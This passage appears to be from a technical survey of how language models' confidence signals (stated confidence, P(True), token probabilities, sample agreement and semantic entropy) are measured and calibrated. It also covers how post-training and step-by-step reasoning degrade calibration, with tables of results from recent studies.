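$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

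Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than the expected calibration error for the same bins. A Wikipedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the leaderboard's figures for February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 |
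| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 |

The two best models on ConfidenceBench had errors of 46 and 50 points here, so good calibration on one set of questions evidently doesn't carry over to a much harder one.

The later version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, was updated in September 2026. Its most accurate model gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. When the benchmark first appeared, errors were above 80 points and accuracies were below 10%. Higher accuracy alone could produce this drop in error, even if the models' stated confidence hadn't changed. A model that states 94% confidence for every answer has an error of 89 points when it gets 5% right, and 39 points when it gets 55% right.

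The second model on the list gets 46.5% right, with an error of 20 points. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this error, so the model's average confidence was at most 66.5%.

The benchmark probably overstates how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions on which a model's confidence is too high. Some reference answers were also wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty items and reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error then fell from 56 to 49 points on the full set, and from 74 to 45 on the corrected questions.

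Other recent tests also found high confidence in wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports on models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in a question-answering test for agents. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80, so a threshold at 80 would have caught only 47. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's stated chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry averaged 62%, but it settled only nine. Those estimates were far too high, but their AUROC was 0.71, so an operator could still have used them to decide which conjectures to try first.

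### P(True) against token probabilities

P(True) needs an extra request, so it is only worth using if it ranks answers better than the token probabilities the system already has. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether it does on five open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

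The models didn't write answers. Phalod computed the length-normalised log-probability of each option's text, took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer, and used a softmax over the options to get its confidence. The same model then judged the chosen answer true or false. A third score used the plain sum of log-probabilities in place of the length-normalised one. The AUROC values were:

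| Model | ARC: normalised | ARC: P(True) | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: normalised | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

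P(True) ranked answers best for three of the five models on the science questions, but it ranked them worse than the plain sum did for all five on the misconceptions. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is well below chance.

The difference affects how often a model must abstain. With errors limited to 10% of the answers it gave, Qwen-7B could answer 46% of the science questions using P(True) and 33% using the plain sum. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 0.3% using P(True) and 12% using the plain sum. At an error limit of 20%, the plain sum was slightly better even on the science questions, with 68% answered against 67%.

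The plain sum sometimes picks a different option, and Phalod scored it on its own picks, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the confidence score and the quality of the answers. The comparison between P(True) and the length-normalised score is cleaner because they share the same answers.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but still accept a fluent falsehood. That would fit the results, since a model that has learned a misconception can use it both to answer and to check the answer. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two question sets differ in many other ways. The models are also small by current standards, and DeepSeek's poor result shows that size alone doesn't predict how well P(True) will work.

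### Round numbers and the wording of the request

When stated confidence falls on a few round numbers, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% for 40 answers out of 100, 90% for 35 and 85% for 25. The system can answer 40, 75 or all 100 questions. To answer 60, it would have to pick 20 of the 35 answers marked 90%, either at random or by using another signal.

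Some models bunch their values more than others. On ConfidenceBench, nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's values were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers tended to be more accurate when it gave higher values.

The wording of the request can matter as much as the choice of model. In the GPT-3.5 results above, asking for the confidence number in a second reply raised the error on science questions from 0.234 to 0.340, and asking for four guesses cut it to 0.065. Xiong and colleagues compared five styles of request and found that none was best overall. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, and asking about the answer in a separate conversation gave the most consistent gains on GPT-4.

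P(True) is also sensitive to wording. When Phalod rephrased the second request as an audit of the answer, Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620. On the science questions, the same change altered AUROC by at most 0.026 for any model. An operator who edits the request should therefore assume the old threshold no longer applies.

### What a model's "possible" is worth

A phrase such as "likely" is easier to read than "70%", but a model may use it for a different probability than people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled a table of 115 such phrases from studies in psychology. The table gives each phrase a probability based on human ratings, 336 per phrase on average. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. The researchers prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use these phrases in their answers, and converted the phrases to numbers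 with the human values, taking the average if an answer contained several.

The resulting score beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Duan, Liu and colleagues say the results are mixed because models often use words like "possible" to express much less doubt than people do. A reader who takes such a word in its usual sense would then trust the answer too little.

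Their remedy, called VOCAL, learns a value $c_i$ for each phrase from marked answers. An answer's confidence $c_y$ is the average of its phrase values, and the method picks the values that minimise the average of

$$-z \log c_y - (1 - z)\log(1 - c_y)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If each answer contains just one phrase, the best value for that phrase is simply the share of those answers that are right. If 150 of 200 answers containing "possible" are right, "possible" gets 0.75, whatever people mean by it. Rare phrases have too little data for this, so VOCAL also pulls phrases with similar meanings towards similar values.

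Duan, Liu and colleagues report that the fitted scores ranked answers better than other signals that use a single answer, and about as well as signals that need several. Tian and colleagues had already found that fitting cut GPT-3.5's calibration error on TruthfulQA from 0.306 to 0.125. Both methods estimate how often a phrase accompanies a correct answer on particular questions, so the values may be wrong for other kinds of questions.

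### Confidence in the model's own answers

Chat models receive conversations with markers that show whether each message came from the user or the model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on where the answer appears. They took multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and placed each of the four options in the conversation twice, once as the model's earlier reply and once inside the user's message, so that only the answer's apparent author changed. Each time, they asked the model how likely the answer was to be right.

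All six open models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, gave higher confidence to the answer presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among seven phrases. The difference varied widely between models. For a stated percentage, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but 1.5 for Llama 3.1-70B.

A simple fix may therefore be to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking about it. On these questions, this lowered the expected calibration error by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. It may also explain part of the benefit that Xiong and colleagues saw from asking in a separate conversation.

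However, the size of the improvement depends on the experiment's design. It used all four options, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right. Almost anything that lowers confidence would improve calibration on such a set. A deployed model that gets 80% of its answers right could end up underconfident after the same change.

Lower confidence doesn't by itself improve the ranking. An operator who adopts the repair would need to check AUROC separately and set the threshold with the answer in the same position as in deployment.

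## Agreement among repeated answers

*Sample agreement* is based on asking a model the same question several times and counting how many answers make a particular claim, in any wording. The count is used to estimate how likely the model is to make that claim. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose providers hide token probabilities.

### From ten answers to one number

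The system draws several answers at a temperature above zero, so that they can differ, and puts answers with the same meaning into one group. It then computes a score from the sizes of the groups. Suppose it asks ten times when a minor painter was born and gets 1841 seven times, 1847 twice and 1851 once, in various wordings. The simplest score is the share of the largest group, 0.7. It goes by the name *self-consistency*, after a method that raises accuracy by taking the majority answer. The other common score is *semantic entropy*, the entropy over the groups:

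$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80$$

The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers give 0 and ten different ones give 2.30.

Agreement and entropy can rank uncertainty differently. When ten answers split five and five, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. When they split seven, two and one, agreement is 0.7 and entropy is 0.80. The even split is therefore more uncertain by agreement but less uncertain by entropy, because entropy rises with the number of different answers as well as with the evenness of the split.

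Both scores are also rough estimates. If the model answers 1841 with probability 0.7, the share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, so six or eight matching answers would not be unusual. Five samples can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from. A share of 0.7 also may not mean a 70% chance of being right. A theory called semantic calibration addresses this question for base models.

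### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Some of the sets supply background passages, but the researchers left these out because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

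For each question, the model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, used to measure accuracy, and ten more at a temperature of 1. GPT-3.5 then grouped the answers by checking whether each new answer and the first member of each existing group implied each other, given the question. If they did, the answer joined that group. If it matched no group, it started a new one. The main version of the score weights each answer by its length-normalised probability. A *discrete* version only counts answers, as in the painter example, and performed about as well.

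Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, P(True) 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state 0.687. Grouping therefore raised the AUROC of entropy by about 0.10.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the discrete version on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which they split into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The score ranked claims better than P(True) did overall, but P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

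All of these models are now old, and P(True) improved with model size in the experiment, so the gap may be narrower today. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect *confabulations*, meaning wrong answers that are arbitrary and change with the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training data. Their AUROC still counts those errors, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

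### Grouping and its alternatives

In one of their own examples, a model asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings because the year doesn't imply the day, so the score wrongly indicated doubt.

Short, structured answers avoid most of this problem. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from two OpenAI and two Claude models and grouped only exact matches, after conversions such as "26.00" to "26". The agreement score had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80. They report that it does as well as semantic entropy, but their version of semantic entropy also used exact matching, so the two scores were bound to be close. The result does show that when the answer is a letter, a number or a pass/fail check, agreement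 gives a usable score without a model that compares meanings.

For free text, many systems turn each answer into a vector and group two answers together if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) had to choose this threshold separately for each of seven tests, and the best values ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. An operator must therefore set this second threshold, and the chosen value may not suit a new kind of question.

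Other methods skip the groups and use the similarities directly. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the average similarity $s$ over all pairs of the $n$ answers:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(r_k, r_j)$$

In the painter example, if the similarity is 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, the sum is 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 and $U$ is 0.46. If the two answers in the second group had been "the early 1840s", with a similarity of 0.5 to "1841", the sum would rise to 68 and $U$ would fall to 0.32. Strict grouping can't account for this partial agreement.

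*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the structure. A language-inference model gives every ordered pair of answers a weight equal to the probability that the first implies the second plus half the probability that they are neutral. The method then arranges the answers into a tree of nested groups and computes an entropy for the whole tree. Zhao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 24 combinations of model and dataset.

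The choice can matter a great deal. These are the AUROC values that Pawar and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, leaving out a test with only 30 questions:

| Test | Entropy over groups | Entropy from graded similarity | Token probabilities over all samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
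| Questions needing several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Each test has between 154 and 200 questions and the confidence intervals overlap, so small differences mean little. But on the summaries and the cheques, the grouped entropy is no better than chance, while a score computed from the same similarities reaches 0.75 or more. The sampled answers differed on both tests, but the grouping step discarded the differences. This is plausible for financial text, because two summaries with different figures can have nearly identical vectors.

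### Ten identical wrong answers

If all ten answers are 1847 but the painter was born in 1841, agreement is 1 and entropy is 0. No method of grouping the answers can detect the error, because they are all the same.

Repeated answers often agree but are wrong. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that in some datasets the unanimous answer was wrong nearly half the time. Pawar and colleagues found that the share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one group ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries, although the higher figure partly reflects their coarse grouping.

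If a quarter of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, even the strictest agreement threshold, which accepts only unanimous answers, leaves an error rate of 25%, whatever statistical guarantee comes with it. The operator needs another signal to identify the wrong ones, and token probabilities help a little. Among questions with unanimous answers, Pawar and colleagues found higher token uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven tests. But depending on the test, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer.

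Ma, Pan and colleagues instead average the logits of the generated tokens. They reason that the softmax discards the logits' absolute size, and that this size reflects how much training the model has had on the subject. On unanimous answers, where entropy always has an AUROC of 0.5, their score reached 0.59 to 0.67. This is better than chance but still weak, and they tested only two models, with 8 and 21 billion parameters. Commercial providers that withhold log-probabilities don't return logits either.

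Some researchers conclude that most errors are now ones that a model repeats. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests models on mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. After an error on the first set, an error on the second was 3.0 times as likely for a Mistral model, 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for Gemini. From these ratios, the paper concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

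These ratios don't establish that, because differences in question difficulty can produce them too. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and guesses on the other half, with an even chance of being wrong each time. Its second answer is wrong half the time after a wrong first answer and one time in six after a correct one. The ratio is 3, the same as Mistral's, even though every error is random.

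A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on altered versions of the same items. Of 2,014 errors, 1,213 (60%) were on items where the model's answers were highly consistent. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three versions.

### Whether larger models repeat their errors more

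Larger models tend to give more consistent answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found that both accuracy and stability across paraphrases rose with size. How well agreement works as an uncertainty signal depends on how many of the remaining errors come with high agreement.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One group compared the nano and mini models on the same questions, and another compared mini with the full model. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

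| Model | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| mini (same questions as nano) | 51% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| mini (same questions as full) | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| full GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |

In both comparisons, more of the larger model's errors had high agreement. The full model was no more accurate than mini but repeated its answers more often, so accepting answers with at least 80% agreement would have included 71% of its errors. Ding found a similar pattern in a small check on Claude, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

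These results may not generalise far, for three reasons. The GPT-4.1 models in the table were not asked to reason before answering, and when GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement answers was 28%. Ding also suspects that some reference answers are wrong, in which case some correct answers would be counted as confident errors. On multiple-choice questions, some of the agreement is on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, and the full model's on 56%.

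Even so, agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness on 50 GPQA questions with mini, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance. Setting a threshold on any one of the three alone would not be reliable.

### Adding a second model

To catch errors that one model repeats, Hamidieh and colleagues replace the similarity among its answers with the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. If a model always answers 1847 and the other models' answers match it a quarter of the time, the disagreement among its own answers is 0, but the combined score is 0.75.

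The experiments covered five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including question answering, translation, summaries and school mathematics. To keep the number of answers equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. The combined score ranked answers better and improved abstention. It helped most where the first model's answers were consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the highest consistency, disagreement across models was clearly greater for wrong answers than for right ones. The combined score also worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, presumably because two good summaries can differ.

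However, different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company matched more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

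Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions and are both wrong on 10%. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. They then agree on 76% of questions, and 7.9% of the shared answers are wrong. Answering only when the two agree therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to about 8%, but it would fall to 4.5% if the models chose among the wrong options at random.

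Newer models show the same overlap. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Since more accurate models share more errors, the gains that Hamidieh and colleagues measured on small models may shrink with stronger ones. Hamidieh's group did find an improvement for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of factual questions, but both models are now old.

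### Questions with several correct answers

Low agreement can also make correct answers look doubtful when a question has more than one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking for an over-the-counter drug for a headache. Of 20 sampled answers, 6 name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen and 2 are wrong. A system that answers "acetaminophen" would have a confidence of 6/20, or 0.3, although 18 of the 20 answers are right.

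To measure the effect, they wrote 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each, such as naming one winner of an award within a range of years. The wider the range, the more winners there are to name. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

| Correct answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Sample agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
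| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement among the larger model's answers fell by 15 points even though the questions became easier, while agreement for the 8-billion-parameter Llama fell by only 6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so alternates among them. P(True) was too high throughout, but it changed less because it judges one answer after the model has written it.

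On a mixture of such questions, a single threshold on agreement would reject good answers to the open ones. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of several likely answers instead of relying on one. They report that this works best on mixed questions and stays competitive on questions with one answer. However, conflicting answers can also produce a high total, as when two incompatible dates with a probability of 0.45 each add up to 0.9. An operator who knows which questions have several answers could use a separate threshold for them.

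### Rephrasing the question

Instead of asking the same question twelve times, a system can ask four paraphrases three times each. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the two approaches with the number of answers held fixed. They used 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 questions from Google searches, and scored disagreement by how widely the answers' vectors spread. The AUROC values for twelve answers were:

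| Model | Questions | One phrasing, 12 answers | Four phrasings, 3 answers each | Six phrasings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | trivia | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | searches | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | trivia | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | searches | 0.681 | 0.729 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | trivia | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | searches | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.779 |

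Paraphrasing the question added 0.03 to 0.05 for the chat models and almost nothing for the base model. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, sampling one answer to each of six phrasings reached 0.849, better than sampling twelve answers to one phrasing. Paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy. Cox and colleagues infer that post-training makes a model more sensitive to wording, and that repeated answers to one phrasing therefore understate its uncertainty.

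These models are several generations old, but wording still affects newer ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* found that Qwen 3's answers varied considerably across paraphrases, even when it reasoned first. But rephrasing exposes only the errors that depend on wording. In the paraphrase tests of *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, 69% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer to every version.

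### Being right every time

Current models are very accurate on easy questions, but repeating and varying them reveals errors that a single try would miss. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 544 short tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. Eighteen models answered each task six times without tools.

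The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four drawn from the six given to each of a family's four tasks, are all right. One wrong answer among the family's 24 lowers the score from 1 to 1/3, because that is the chance that four answers drawn from the affected task's six are all right.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, their strict scores would have been 70% and 23%. They did better because their errors cluster on particular tasks.

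The absolute figures come from a selected set of tasks, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People found them fairly easy but not trivial, and one person working without tools got 90.8% of the original tasks right.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from tasks it failed only sometimes. Repeating the question would expose the tasks it failed sometimes, but would expose those it failed every time only if its wrong answers differed from each other.

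The published scores don't support a general rule that stronger models fail more consistently. When a model got a task wrong at least once in four tries, the chance that it got all four wrong was between 35% and 55% for 17 of the models, with no clear trend by strength. The chance was 84% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, which suggests that repeating a question would reveal few of that model's remaining errors.

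A second model would often have failed on the same tasks. In one task family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 in total for the other three tasks.

### The cost per answer

Ten samples require roughly ten times as much generated text as one answer, which is little for a one-line reply but a lot for a reasoning model. Gemini 4 Neon used an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens per task in the test by Kelly and colleagues, so ten samples would take nearly 100,000 tokens for a task that people typically solve in a minute or two.

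Grouping the answers adds computation. The method of Farquhar and colleagues requires 18 checks of whether one answer implies another when ten answers all agree, and 90 when they all differ. Exact matching takes almost no computation, and comparing vectors requires only one short computation per answer.

A system can use fewer samples by stopping once the answers agree. In a simulation on his existing data, Ding needed an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate for the majority answer. Sampling stops soonest when the first few answers match, even if they are wrong, so early stopping takes the fewest samples on the errors that agreement can't detect.

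## How post-training and step-by-step reasoning change the signals

If seven of ten sampled answers agree, the answer they share may be right much more or much less than 70% of the time. In base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, the rate of agreement tends to be close to the rate of correct answers. Further training often widens the gap between them, and letting the model reason before it answers can also widen it.

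### Why a base model tends to be calibrated

Pretraining lowers a model's *loss*, the negative log-probability it assigns to the text that comes next. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that lowering the loss also removes many calibration errors, although calibration is not the training goal.

Suppose that, on some set of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting every wording of it, and this answer is right only 60% of the time. Making all those wordings a little less likely, and everything else a little more likely, would lower the loss. Let $c$ be the confidence and $a$ the accuracy. Multiply the probability of each wording by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

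$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau$$

With confidence $c = 0.7$ and accuracy $a = 0.6$, the best choice is $\tau = -0.44$, which reduces the confidence to 0.6 and the loss by 0.023 per question. The slope of the loss at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, so a shift of this kind can lower the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ, but not when they are equal.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such shift, chosen separately for each confidence level, would lower its loss. They call the second property *local loss optimality*.

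The theorem doesn't show that real models reach this point. Showing that would take two more steps, both partly conjecture. One step assumes that pretraining finds every improvement of this kind that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier work proved only a related, weaker claim.

The other step concerns which shifts are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token, before it has written the answer. For the painter born in 1841, suppose the model gives that date 70% of the time. Before rescaling, the shift multiplies the probability of opening with "1841" by 0.64 and leaves the probability of opening with "1847" unchanged. An opening such as "He" can still lead to either date. If 70% of the answers that start with "He" end in 1841, its factor is 0.75, which the rescaling cancels exactly, so the probability of opening with "He" stays the same.

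To compute these factors, the model must estimate at each point how likely its answer is to end up as 1841. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small calculation is enough given this estimate. This makes the shift easy to represent, but it is still a conjecture that training would learn it.

The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, because they can usually predict the spread of their own answers from the question alone, without knowing which answer is right. Post-training can break this calibration if it uses a different kind of loss. Reasoning can break it too, since a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it.

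The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore don't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

### Tests on base models

More than 650 experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four sets: school mathematics, mathematics mostly at competition level, trivia and hard factual questions. Each model received five worked examples and then gave 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. Confidence was the share of answers that fell in the largest group. The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics, step-by-step reasoning.

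Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. A small model can be wrong most of the time and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough.

In a further test of the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well, and high for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. These results match the theory, though they come from just 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of school problems.

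These results apply to agreement among samples and don't extend to a base model's *stated* confidence.

### What post-training does

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model, and the second had learned to imitate example answers through training with the same kind of loss as pretraining. The third had a further training stage called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

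The best-known early example is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. According to the summary in Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, the base model was well calibrated, and training on human ratings made its calibration worse.

More recent figures come from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who also measured the probability of the answer letters on their multiple-choice questions. They ran each post-trained model both with and without the chat markers. These are the expected calibration errors:

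| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, base to chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8 to 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0 to 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7 to 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4 to 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5 to 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0 to 74.5 |

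Post-training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. On average it added 13 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Asking for confidence directly, through P(True), stated percentages or verbal phrases, also produced higher calibration errors in all six post-trained chat models than in their base models.

Gemma 3 4B gets about 42% of the questions wrong in the chat format, and its calibration error is also 0.42, as it would be if the model put nearly all its probability on one letter every time. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, call this *polarisation* and found it in many post-trained models, though mostly not in Mistral's. They distinguish it from ordinary overconfidence, where scores can still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, because a fully polarised score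 is the same for both.

Polarisation also affects P(True) because it is computed from token probabilities. In tests on long scientific and mathematical answers, many models gave P(True) values near 1 whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability was close to zero for every answer, since it multiplied the scores of hundreds of tokens.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Reasoning produced large calibration errors even without post-training. On the competition-level problems, Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had errors of 0.017 to 0.031 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 when they reasoned first.

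The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose each attempt at a problem is right 60% of the time, and the wrong attempts all give different answers. Over 50 attempts, the most common answer is almost certainly right, but its share is only about 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on school mathematics. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident there, but overconfident on the harder problems. An operator therefore can't correct for reasoning by always raising or always lowering the confidence.

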